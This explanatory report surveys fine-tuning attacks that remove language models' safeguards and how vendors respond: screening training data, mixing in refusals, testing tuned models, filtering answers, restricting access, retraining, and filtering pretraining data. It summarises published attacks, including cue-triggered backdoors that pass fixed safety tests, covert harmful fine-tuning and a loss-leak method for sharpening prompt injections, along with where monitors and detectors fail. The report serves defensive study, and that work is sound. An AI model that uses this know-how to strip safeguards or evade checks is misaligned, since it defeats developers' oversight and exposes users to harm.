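# Patching, retraining and retiring models after a fine-tuning attack is discovered

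## Fine-tuning attacks and the three places a model can run

A fine-tuning attack is further training that removes or weakens the safeguards a developer built into a language model. Some attackers use the customisation services that AI companies sell. Others download a publicly released model and train it themselves. After an attack is discovered, a company may be able to fix the weakness, train a more resistant model, or withdraw the models that customers have already altered. Its options depend mostly on where the model runs and who holds its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

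### Weights, safety training and adapters

Those numbers are the model's weights. A language model converts text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by a long series of large tables (matrices), and ends with a probability for each possible next word. Most of the weights are entries in those tables, and anyone who has them can run the model and train it further. The developer sets the weights in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the science, distinguishes pre-training, in which a model learns patterns from a very large body of data, from post-training, in which the developer refines its capabilities and behaviour. Safety training is part of post-training. The developer trains the model on examples and feedback until it declines, say, to help build a weapon.

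Fine-tuning means training a model on additional data after that initial training, usually to fit it to a task such as sorting support tickets or writing in a company's house style. Much of safety training is fine-tuning too. It adjusts the same weights by the same kind of procedure, and no separate block of weights holds the refusals, so a developer has no such block to lock. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI models, sums up several years of experiments by describing such safety behaviour as shallow and cheap to reverse for anyone with the weights.

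The model that a fine-tuning job starts from is the base model. (Researchers often keep that term for a model that has had no safety training yet; in a tuning service the base model normally comes with the vendor's safety training included.) The result of the job is a fine-tuned model. In the plainest version of the procedure every weight can change, so each fine-tuned model is a full-size copy, which gets expensive quickly. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method that many developers now use instead. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition, called an adapter:

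$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $W$ is one of the model's original matrices, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and $W'$ is the matrix the fine-tuned model effectively uses. The adapter consists of $B$, which has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$, which has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Their product has the same shape as $W$, so the two can be added. The adapter has far fewer weights than $W$ because $r$, its rank, is small. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 4,096 × 16 weights in $B$ and the same number in $A$, a total of about 131,000, or 0.8% of the original. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the adapter changes nothing at the beginning of training.

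For GPT-3, a model of 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The base model and a hundred tuned versions then take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. An operator can add $BA$ into $W$ permanently, or keep it as a separate file and load it when a request comes in. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of adapters at once from one shared base model.

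Once an attack is discovered, a company that keeps adapters separate can stop loading one customer's file without affecting other customers. But an adapter is a difference from one particular $W$, so if the company replaces the base model with a retrained one, combining the old adapter with the new weights produces a model that nobody has trained or tested. A 35-megabyte file is also easy to share, which helps hobbyists but also helps anyone who has made an adapter that strips the safeguards from a public model.

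### Inside a tuning service

A closed model's weights stay with the vendor. Customers use the model over a network and, if the vendor permits fine-tuning, fine-tune it through a tuning service. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide lists four steps for the customer: collect examples, upload them, start a job, and evaluate the result.

The customer uploads a file of sample prompts with the answers the model should give, and the service checks the file before training starts. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes scanning it for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If anything exceeds a severity threshold, the job fails and the customer learns which categories caused the failure. Customers cannot adjust the thresholds.

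Training then runs on the vendor's machines. The customer gets back a model name to use in requests and never handles the weights. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the company also saves a usable copy of the model from each of the last three passes through the data, so one job can produce several working models. A customer can also start a new job from an earlier fine-tuned model, so a single upload can lead to a series of models, each trained from the one before.

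The provider then tests the finished model for safety. OpenAI tests it in 13 categories, including illicit advice, self-harm instructions and sexual content involving minors, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any one category fail. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and saves only whether the model is deployable. This protects the customer's privacy, but anyone who later doubts the result has to rerun the test.

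Once a model passes and goes into service, the vendor can still put filters around it. Microsoft, for example, applies default content filters to nearly all the OpenAI models it hosts. The last step is to monitor how the model is used. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lists safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and misalignment monitoring among the safeguards the company applies itself.

A vendor has at least three chances to catch an attack: in the fine-tuning data, in the finished model, and in the model's answers as it gives them. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists the same three and warns that checks on the first two can both miss an attack, since a dataset can look innocuous and the resulting model can look benign under evaluation.

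Providers can also close their tuning services. OpenAI closed its self-serve tuning platform to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI shuts down their base models.

### What an attack achieves

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) define a fine-tuning attack as an attacker's interference with the training data, the weight changes, an adapter or the training interface that leaves the model's behaviour outside its expected safety limits after the update. They distinguish this from safety drift, a departure from the original safety policy that can follow from ordinary fine-tuning. A vendor that finds a weakened model on its servers therefore cannot assume that the customer meant harm.

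In the 2024 policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Peter Henderson, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that ten training examples and less than $0.20 were enough to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answer a wide range of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on popular, harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards, though by less.

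Vendors then tightened their checks, with some effect. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) report in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that the early published attacks on closed models no longer worked, but that their own attacks did. The team, mostly from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, tested five OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, three of Google's Gemini models, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The services for the OpenAI and Anthropic models screened fine-tuning jobs for harmful content, but the Google service they used did not. A fine-tuning job on a closed model cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

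They measured the damage with StrongREJECT, a set of 60 harmful requests. A second model scores each answer from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (specific and convincing help). *Illusory Safety*, an interim report published that February (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. No model scored above 6% before tuning, and every model scored above 80% afterwards. In the full paper, the strongest attacks also reached 0.8 or more, while several of the better-known attacks that rely only on wording, without training, stayed below 0.6. The fine-tuning attacks generally didn't make the models less capable. On a broad exam of academic knowledge, three of four OpenAI models did about as well as before, and GPT-4.1 mini did worse.

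Murphy and colleagues note that the score measures whether an answer is direct and plausible, but not whether it is correct. They showed that the models became willing to help with nearly anything. How much harm a willing model could do depends on its abilities, which they did not measure. The models they tested are now well behind the frontier.

Murphy and colleagues conclude that companies and policymakers should treat the release of any tunable model as the release of its "evil twin" too, which is equally capable and can be used for any malicious purpose within its abilities. This seems right as a rule for deciding what to release, because a developer that cannot guarantee the safeguards ought to assess the model without them. It describes what happens afterwards less well, because a closed model's twin stays on the vendor's machines, where the vendor can inspect, filter or delete it.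 The February report itself notes that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped the attacks on the closed models. The team told some of the affected companies before publication, and vendors have documented some of their own fixes.

### Where the model runs

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Many customers instead pay a host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines and often fine-tunes them as well. Microsoft, for instance, has offered to fine-tune a model from the French developer Mistral on infrastructure that Microsoft manages. So a model can run in three places, and control over it differs in each.

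| | Closed vendor's servers | Host's servers | User's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the weights | The vendor; customers only through its tuning service | The host, for the copies it runs; customers through the host's tuning service | The user |
| Who can see the use | The vendor | The host, but not necessarily the developer | The user |
| Who can cut off access | The vendor, for one customer or for all | The host, for its own customers | Nobody except the user |

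The left-hand column simplifies slightly, because a closed model may also run on a partner's cloud. Murphy and colleagues accessed Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon, and Microsoft announced that from April 2026 it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o. Customers still have no access to the weights, but two companies now have to apply any fix. Services from the same company can also differ. Murphy and colleagues caution that the Gemini results they obtained through Google's cloud platform may not hold for Google's separate Gemini interface, whose safety behaviour is substantially different.

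A host can do nearly everything on its own machines that a closed vendor can, including screening training data, testing the tuned models, watching traffic and closing accounts. But the customer can leave and use the same model elsewhere. OpenAI tells users of its open-weight gpt-oss models that they can download the weights and run them locally or in a cloud, or use the hosted services of Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. The release therefore belongs in both the second and third columns of the table.

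When a model runs on a user's own machine, the developer has no power over it. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the models past their refusals, and that it could then neither add mitigations nor revoke access. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) take the same view in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models. They observe that many standard safety protocols assume the developer can gate access, monitor use or roll back a release. They also note that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Smaller models don't have this barrier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), people have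 already fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to disable safeguards or to perform harmful tasks.

The Stanford brief held that removing safeguards was just as easy and affordable on closed models as on open ones, and that tuning services bring the risk of closed models close to that of open ones. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* counters that removal is far cheaper, and irreversible, once weights are public. The cost gap looks real but unimportant. Murphy and colleagues needed about 15 minutes on high-end chips to tune each of two small open models, against $50 and a few hours for a closed one, and $50 will not deter a serious attacker. The important difference is irreversibility. The Stanford comparison describes the moment of the attack fairly well, but it leaves out what the vendor of a closed model can do afterward.

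### Patch, retrain, revoke, retire

A vendor has four distinct responses, and they reach different models.

A patch is a change to the service or the model meant to stop a known attack, such as a stricter data check or a new filter on answers. It can be quick, but which models it covers depends on the step it changes. A filter on answers covers every model behind it, old or new, while a stricter data check does nothing about models already trained on data that passed the old check.

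Developers retrain to produce a new base model whose safeguards they hope will survive fine-tuning better. Retraining does not change the weights of the old base model or of the fine-tuned models that customers made from it.

Revocation ends access to one customer's fine-tuned model or account. Someone first has to identify the model, any saved copies, and any models later trained from it.

Retiring a model withdraws it from everyone. OpenAI first deprecates a model, announcing an end date while it still runs, and then shuts it down. Fine-tuned versions follow the same schedule as their base model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both of which Murphy and colleagues attacked, are due to shut down on 14 January 2027 as part of the ordinary turnover of models. Customers' fine-tuned versions will shut down with them, whether or not anyone tampered with those versions.

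With an open-weight model, different parties carry out the four responses. The developer can retrain the model and publish a successor. A host can patch its own service, revoke a customer's access and retire the model from its catalogue. A copy on someone's own disk stays unchanged until its owner chooses to replace it.

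## Changing the tuning service after an attack is reported

A vendor can change its tuning service without altering any model's weights. It can check customers' data more strictly, narrow the training settings they may choose, mix safety examples into their data, test the tuned models more rigorously, filter the models' answers, or limit who may tune at all. Most of these changes can take effect with the next job or request, so they are usually the quickest response to an attack, though they also affect every honest customer.

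### From a report to a fix

Vendors often learn of a new attack from researchers, who report it privately and wait before publishing. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on GPT-4 that the researchers found after OpenAI invited them to test its tuning service early. They told OpenAI about it more than 90 days before publishing. At publication, OpenAI still limited GPT-4 tuning to trusted commercial partners, so ordinary customers could not have repeated the attack even if OpenAI had not changed the service.

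In *No, of course I can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked models that paying customers could already tune. After training on data that looked harmless, GPT-4o complied with 57% of a set of harmful requests, up from 9%, and Claude 3 Haiku with 72%, up from 1%. The team first told OpenAI about the attack on 17 January 2025 and filed a formal bug report on 23 January. OpenAI acknowledged the weakness and paid a bounty (a reward for a valid report) on 21 February, 35 days after the first contact. According to the team's project page, *Using Harmless Data to create Harmful AI*, Anthropic received the report on 5 February and acknowledged it on 18 February.

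Each company endorsed a short statement for publication, confirming that the company understood the vulnerability and allowed the team to publish. Neither statement mentions a fix. A bounty doesn't imply a fix either, since companies pay bounties for genuine findings whether or not they fix the vulnerability.

Neither company appears to have announced a fix since, and evidence suggests that OpenAI did not fully fix the problem. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) reproduced the attack that Kazdan and colleagues had reported, to create attacked models for testing a detector. They used OpenAI's own tuning service and a version of GPT-4.1 dated 14 April 2025, and confirmed that the attack still worked at least seven weeks after the bounty. OpenAI may have changed something in the meantime, but not enough to stop the attack. Egler and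 colleagues did not try it on a Claude model, so their work does not show whether Anthropic fixed the problem.

### Limits on training settings: the Gemini case

Google's response to a 2024 report is much better documented. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker could use Gemini's tuning service to gather information about the base model without making an unsafe model. They used this information to improve prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text such as an email or a web page that cause an AI assistant to obey the attacker instead of the user. Success rates rose from about 28% to 65% against Gemini 1.5 Flash and from about 43% to 82% against Gemini 1.0 Pro, for less than $10 in total. The attack could have harmed people using the ordinary models. Google had no harmful fine-tuned model to find and withdraw, and the tuning jobs looked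 like any other customer's.

The information came from the loss, a number that the service reports as training proceeds. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$, the loss is in essence

$$L = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that answer. Developers watch the loss because a falling value means that the model is learning their examples. But the formula also works backwards, and anyone who knows $L$ knows how likely the model was to give $y$. Several vendors had stopped releasing such probabilities through their ordinary interfaces, or released only a few of them, because attackers can use them to refine a prompt step by step.

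How much an attacker can learn about the base model from the loss depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the batch size, which is the number of examples in each step. Google's service had accepted learning rates down to $10^{-45}$, roughly the smallest positive value that the common 32-bit number format can hold, so it effectively had no lower limit. Training at such a rate leaves the model practically unchanged, so the reported loss is essentially the base model's own. The service had also accepted a batch size of 1, which ties each reported loss to a single example.

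Labunets and colleagues reported the attack to Google on 18 November 2024, and Google deployed its fix about four and a half months later, in early April 2025. Google described the fix as "capping the learning rate", but it set a minimum learning rate of $10^{-3}$. Every training step now changes the weights appreciably, so the reported losses soon come from a model that differs from the one under attack. Google also set a minimum batch size of 4, so each reported loss combines at least four examples and doesn't reveal their individual losses.

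Developers lose some control over training. Labunets and colleagues point out that small learning rates often make training more stable and that the best rate varies with the size of the dataset. Larger batches also mean fewer adjustments per pass through the data. With 12 examples, a developer used to get 12 small adjustments per pass and now gets at most three. The researchers doubt that restricting settings can work as a general defence, because the restrictions limit developers as well as attackers. In this case they seem worthwhile, since no legitimate job needs a learning rate anywhere near $10^{-45}$ and the developers affected are the smaller group whose jobs would train best somewhat below $10^{-3}$.

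A limit like this is simple to build, since the service only has to reject values outside a range. Google presumably spent most of the four and a half months deciding what to do and checking the effect on customers, though it has not explained the delay. OpenAI introduced its own minimum around January 2025, while Labunets and colleagues were still experimenting on its models and before they had reported anything to it. They don't know why OpenAI made the change. Google's fix is confirmed only for the Gemini interface. Google also offered tuning through Vertex AI, its cloud platform, but an authorisation error kept the researchers from rechecking the limits there in April.

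### Screening the training data

Most attacks that strip a model's safeguards do it through the training data, so vendors have put much of their effort into checking what customers upload. The early checks were weak. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, the study behind the Stanford brief, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) submitted 100 openly harmful examples to OpenAI's tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the service flagged none of them. The team then tried three general-purpose moderation tools on the same examples. OpenAI's public tool flagged 17% of the harmful requests and 21% of the harmful answers, and the other two flagged between 4% and 27%. GPT-4, instructed to act as a judge, gave all 100 its highest harm score, so better screening was already possible at the time.

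By 2024 OpenAI had clearly improved its check. When Halawi and colleagues submitted a dataset of openly harmful examples, the service flagged 99% of the data and rejected the job. The two teams used different datasets, so the figures aren't a strict before-and-after measurement, but a change from none to nearly all is too large for the choice of data to explain. Kazdan and colleagues had the same experience with GPT-4o in early 2025, when OpenAI blocked their openly harmful dataset outright. (The Google service that Murphy and colleagues attacked still had no such check.)

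Screening stops the crudest attack, which takes no skill, but it does much less against data in which each example looks innocent. In 2023 even the GPT-4 judge flagged none of a second set of ten examples, which contained no overtly harmful content and still removed most of the model's refusals. In 2025 Egler and colleagues ran eight attack datasets through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them.

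Stricter screening has a drawback, because the tools also flag harmless text. Kazdan and colleagues ran OpenAI's public tool over HelpSteer, a public dataset of prompts and helpful answers, and it flagged about 10% of the examples. Egler and colleagues found that it flagged a passage musing that people fear death without knowing what it is. The tool recognised only 60% of a standard set of harmful requests. A vendor that lowers the threshold to catch more of them will also reject more harmless text.

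Much then depends on how many flagged examples a vendor tolerates. Halawi and colleagues described OpenAI's service in 2024 as rejecting a dataset if it flagged even one row. Nobody could train on HelpSteer under that rule if the service's tool flagged text as readily as the public one. OpenAI's later error message refers to "too many examples" that break its policies, but the company doesn't publish the limit.

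Some customers need the material that a screen removes. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, describes an organisation that was building a classifier and needed its flagged examples. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to modify the content filters on its deployed models, but its training job still failed, with an error report that listed violence in the data. Microsoft states that the thresholds for tuning are separate from any custom filter settings. An approval process for tuning data would help customers like this one, although attackers could also apply for approval.

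In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a 2025 post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that the service had rejected a dataset as an unsafe training file for GPT-4.1 mini and several other models. The customer had checked every entry with OpenAI's public moderation tool at a very sensitive setting and found nothing. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the same file worked without trouble. Another customer complained of spending time and money on a dataset "only to have the same data set blocked a month later". These are individual complaints, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how common such rejections are or whether every one was a mistake. But they suggest that the tuning service uses a different check from the public tool, one that customers cannot run on their data in advance.

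The GPT-3.5 detail also suggests that OpenAI applied looser checks to its older models, and two studies are consistent with this. The 2023 attack, which used ten innocent-looking examples, still worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo when Egler and colleagues tried it two years after its publication. Kazdan and colleagues tried a version of it on GPT-4o, and the resulting model complied with fewer harmful requests than the original, which led them to suspect stricter moderation of fine-tuned models. The two teams used different amounts of data and training, so their results are only roughly comparable. A vendor that tightens the service for its newest model can easily leave an older one exposed.

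Screening also means that the vendor reads its customers' data, and Qi and colleagues raised concerns about privacy and intellectual property. Microsoft addresses these concerns by running its evaluations in a private workspace for each customer, in the same region as the customer's other Azure resources, and by storing no training data for the evaluations. It doesn't charge for a job that fails the check. A vendor can replace a screening tool quickly, and the new one applies from the next upload.

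### Mixing in safety examples

A vendor can also accept the customer's data and add its own examples of the model refusing harmful requests, so that fine-tuning repeats some of the safety training. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. They gave each fine-tuned model 330 harmful requests and counted the answers that GPT-4, acting as the judge, rated most harmful on its scale.

| Customer's data | Harmful answers with nothing added | Harmful answers after adding safety examples (number added) |
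|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 91.8% | 72.1% (10), 26.4% (50), 23.0% (100) |
| 10 examples with no overtly harmful content | 87.3% | 43.3% (3), 40.0% (5), 13.0% (10) |
| Alpaca, a harmless public dataset | 31.8% | 21.8% (250), 19.7% (500), 22.1% (1,000) |

Adding safety examples has a large effect, but it levels off. Going from 50 to 100 examples lowered the rate by only another 3.4 percentage points in the first row, and in the last row 1,000 examples did no better than 250. Before training on the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer to 1.8% of the requests, and none of the mixtures brought it back to that rate. Qi and colleagues expected a gap, because OpenAI had built the original safeguards with a more elaborate method than adding a few refusals to a training file.

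The last row matters most for ordinary business, since those customers mean no harm and would probably welcome a safer model. Mixing is gentler on them than screening because it rejects nobody, but it makes training longer. In January 2025 OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of training data, and Kazdan and colleagues estimated that 10,000 examples could easily cost more than $1,000. Matching each of those with a safety example of similar length would double the amount of training and raise the cost. The added refusals might also make a model too cautious for some legitimate tasks, a trade-off that Qi and colleagues left to later work.

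A vendor can start mixing safety examples into the tuning data with the next job, using examples it already has from training the base model. That makes mixing much quicker to introduce than a base model retrained to resist tuning.

### Testing the finished model

Unlike screening, a test before deployment checks the fine-tuned model rather than the training data, so it can catch damage from datasets that look harmless, including damage the customer never intended. Microsoft tests each fine-tuned model on Azure through a simulated conversation, following the same approach as in its tests of base models. If the model fails, Microsoft doesn't charge the customer for the training and sends an error message that names the categories of harm and suggests reviewing the data and resubmitting the job. OpenAI also shows customers their results for each of its 13 categories, so that they can choose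 better training data for the ones they failed. This feedback helps honest developers, but attackers can also use it to see how close their last attempt came to passing.

The tests have also failed models trained by honest customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had failed the safety test. The customer then retrained on an older dataset, using the same settings as a run that had passed, and the new model failed too. The training examples paired requests to analyse data with step-by-step plans. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, and that customers might have to wait a day or two before retrying rejected jobs.

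That exchange shows how quickly a vendor can tighten or loosen a test. Something had evidently changed on OpenAI's side without the customer's knowledge, and the correction reached everyone within days at most. A business that retrains its model every month has to allow for such changes, because a dataset that passed before may fail the next time.

A fixed set of test questions can reveal only the behaviour those questions trigger. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to behave badly only when it received a particular cue. It gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of the ordinary test requests, little more than the original model, but to 63.3% when the cue was added. The GPT-4 model that Halawi and colleagues attacked refused every harmful request in a plain-English test, but complied with 99% of them when they were written in the form it had learned from the attack.

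Egler and colleagues tried to overcome this by replacing the fixed test with an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent reads the training data, identifies what the data might teach, and questions the original and fine-tuned models to see whether they differ. It then assigns a risk score from 0 to 10. The team ran it 20 times on each of 13 models, eight produced by known attacks and five harmless. When the agent had all its tools and a score of 9 or more counted as an attack, it caught 56.2% of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%.

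The 1% false-alarm rate is fragile because it reflects a single false alarm in 100 audits, 20 for each of five harmless models. When the team set the threshold high enough to avoid that false alarm, detection fell to 6.2%. A more elaborate version, in which one agent reviews ten earlier audits and then investigates further, seems more promising. It caught 49.4% of the attacks without any false alarms.

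False alarms matter because attacks are presumably rare. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 tuning jobs are hostile. A detector with the agent's headline figures would flag about six of them, along with roughly 100 honest jobs, so about 95% of the flagged jobs would be honest. A vendor could hardly reject jobs because of a flag alone, but its staff could review about a hundred cases. Some of the false alarms are partly justified, since harmless training had weakened the safeguards of some of the five models.

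Price is not much of an obstacle. A simple audit, which only reads the data and questions the models, took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with $120 for the team's average tuning job. However, it caught just 20.3% of attacks at the same false alarm rate. The version with ten preliminary audits would cost more than $10. Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably do better, but attackers can use current models too.

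### Filtering answers and watching accounts

A filter on answers is the most useful emergency measure, because it works as soon as the vendor switches it on and also covers models that customers have already tuned. Murphy and colleagues held in their interim report that a simple filter would have stopped their attacks on closed models. Kazdan and colleagues had more mixed results on small open models with Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to recognise harmful text. On one Llama model, it cut the success rate of an older attack from 73% to 11%, but that of their own attack only from 56% to 47%. On a model that they had trained on openly harmful data, the success rate fell only from 96% to 82%. A large vendor's own filters may well be better than a small public one.

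Kazdan and colleagues also tested a measure that, according to the project page, needs no extra computing. The original model, with its safeguards intact, writes the first 15 tokens of each answer, and the fine-tuned model continues from there. On average this cut the success of two older attacks by 71%, because those attacks mainly changed how the model began its answers. It did little against the team's own attack. It would also hinder customers who tune a model so that its answers begin in a fixed format.

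Adaptive attackers have beaten all of these layers. Li and colleagues cite an attack on GPT-4 that defeated a combination of data screening, added safety examples, testing and output filters. The layers still help because they block easy attacks, and an attacker who has to experiment leaves behind rejected jobs and suspicious requests. OpenAI can restrict an account after repeated suspicious activity in its tuning service, according to Kazdan and colleagues.

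OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide describes how the company acts on such signs for GPT-5 and later models. OpenAI sorts requests by risk and may hold back an answer while it runs further checks. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI can also block a single end user of a customer's product if the customer attaches an identifier to each user's requests. It currently focuses on suspicious biology and chemistry requests. It is unclear how far these measures protect against misuse of fine-tuned models. The guide states that all fine-tuned models go through safety checks, but it describes these measures only for GPT-5 and later models, while OpenAI's supervised tuning guide lists only models from the GPT-4.1 family.

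This slows answers for honest users and occasionally blocks them wrongly. A wrongful block can be serious, because OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. The company runs a special access programme for life scientists whose work resembles what the filters are designed to detect.

### Restricting who may tune

The bluntest change is to stop offering tuning to the general public. A vendor can do this in a day without understanding the attack, and it also works against attacks that nobody has discovered yet. For models far more capable than the open-weight models of their time, Halawi and colleagues suggested offering tuning only to trusted partners and monitoring how they use it. They offered this as a possible compromise because they thought attackers might keep breaking tuning services' defences after deployment.

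OpenAI's restriction on GPT-4 tuning in 2024 fitted that advice, but the company allowed tuning more widely on later models. By January 2025, Kazdan and colleagues could tune GPT-4o for about $85. OpenAI has since closed its self-serve platform to new customers as part of winding it down. Restricting access hurts honest customers more than any other measure here. Small firms and independent researchers are the most likely to lose access because they have the least chance of becoming trusted partners. A trusted partner could still misuse its access or lose its credentials to someone who would, so a vendor still needs the other checks for the customers it lets in.

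## Retraining the base model to resist fine-tuning

Changing the tuning service does not make the underlying model any harder to alter. The developer can also try to produce a new base model whose safeguards are harder to remove by fine-tuning. This adds a second barrier behind the service's own checks for a closed model, and it may be the only barrier for an open-weight model.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts published defences by when they act. Some act during fine-tuning, such as mixing in safety examples, and others repair the model afterwards. Both kinds require a company to control the fine-tuning. Defences that the developer builds in before release stay with the weights, so they can work on both open and closed models.

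A host usually can't retrain the base model, because it has the open weights but rarely the pretraining data or the computing power to start again without the hazardous data. It could give its own copy more safety training, but customers who chose the published model would then get one that behaves differently and perhaps less well, while the original stayed available elsewhere. A cloud partner that serves a closed model can do even less, because the vendor decides how the weights change.

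### More safety training

Safety training is the simplest thing to redo after an attack. The developer collects more harmful requests, including ones like those the attacked model answered, and pairs each with a refusal. It trains the model on these pairs, often with a method that also rewards the model for preferring the refusal to a harmful answer, and then checks that the model still does its ordinary work. This starts from a finished model, so it costs far less than pretraining a new one.

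Attempts to retrain models to resist fine-tuning have had poor results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that hostile fine-tuning can consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred training steps, and sometimes far fewer. They argue that post-training changes how a model uses its knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge, so a little more training can recover it.

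They also tested circuit breaking, a more elaborate form of post-training that scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text while leaving its processing of harmless text unchanged. The protection quickly faded when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. An honest customer of a fine-tuning service could therefore remove such a safeguard without noticing.

Hossain and colleagues looked more broadly at ordinary post-training, testing 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, against nine kinds of tampering, a few of them harmless customisation. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest score on StrongREJECT, the 0-to-1 measure of harmful help that Murphy and colleagues used. They excluded settings that cost the model more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge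 and reasoning, because a badly damaged model can agree to everything and still be useless to an attacker. Without this limit, one model's exam score fell from 59% to 18%.

Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Post-training made little difference, and the direction varied. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the post-trained 4-billion-weight model averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the version without post-training. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the post-trained models usually ended up slightly worse. After the attack, they refused about as often as those without post-training, but gave better answers when they complied because post-training had made them better assistants.

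Size didn't protect the models either. In a smaller experiment, the same attack brought an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model to 0.83 and a 70-billion-weight one to 0.93. If a vendor responds to an attack with another round of refusal training, much the same attack will probably work on the new model.

### Removing hazardous material before training

If training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in it, a developer can try to keep the model from learning that knowledge in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues at the non-profit lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford did this for biology that could be relevant to weapons. They used WMDP-Bio, a set of relatively harmless expert questions, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

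Their filter works in two stages. A program first searched every document in the training data for key terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 papers on the subject. It kept any document with fewer than two of those terms, which covered about 92% of the main dataset. The rest could go to a small classifier, a model trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology, which decided what to remove. The word search saves computing because the classifier has to read only a small share of the data. Filtering used about 0.83% of the computing that training the model took, and ran for around a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

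A developer can filter more cautiously but less precisely by skipping the classifier and discarding every document that the word list catches. The team did this in the main phase of training and removed 8.4% of the documents. In a shorter final phase, they compared both approaches. The word list alone removed 9.4% of the documents, and adding the classifier reduced that to 5.0%.

They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. They attacked each model by fine-tuning it for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of material the filter removes, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier post-training defences had withstood. The filtered models still resisted after the full attack, and they showed no observed loss of unrelated ability. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had worn away the circuit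 breaking, did not restore the missing knowledge.

This is the best result for any method here, but 10,000 steps is a small attack. It took about 17 hours on two chips and used less than 0.06% as much data as the model's training. Anyone who can run this attack could run a longer one at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the data may be harder to get than the computing power. The WMDP datasets and questions together cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would need scarcer expertise.

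Filtering also leaves two gaps. A model that lacks a fact can still use it when somebody pastes in a paper or connects a search tool. Circuit breaking partly closed this gap in the team's tests, but no combination of defences survived fine-tuning together with supplied documents. (For a closed vendor the gap has a use, since the vendor could connect a filtered model to a specialist database for trusted customers only.)

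The other gap matters more for attacks that make a model willing to help with almost anything. Filtering removes specific knowledge, and willingness doesn't depend on that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. An attacker can still train the refusals out of a filtered model, which will then comply with every request but do badly at those that need the missing facts. The models in the study were also small, had no chat training, and were tested on multiple-choice and short factual questions, so the result may not carry over fully to a frontier assistant.

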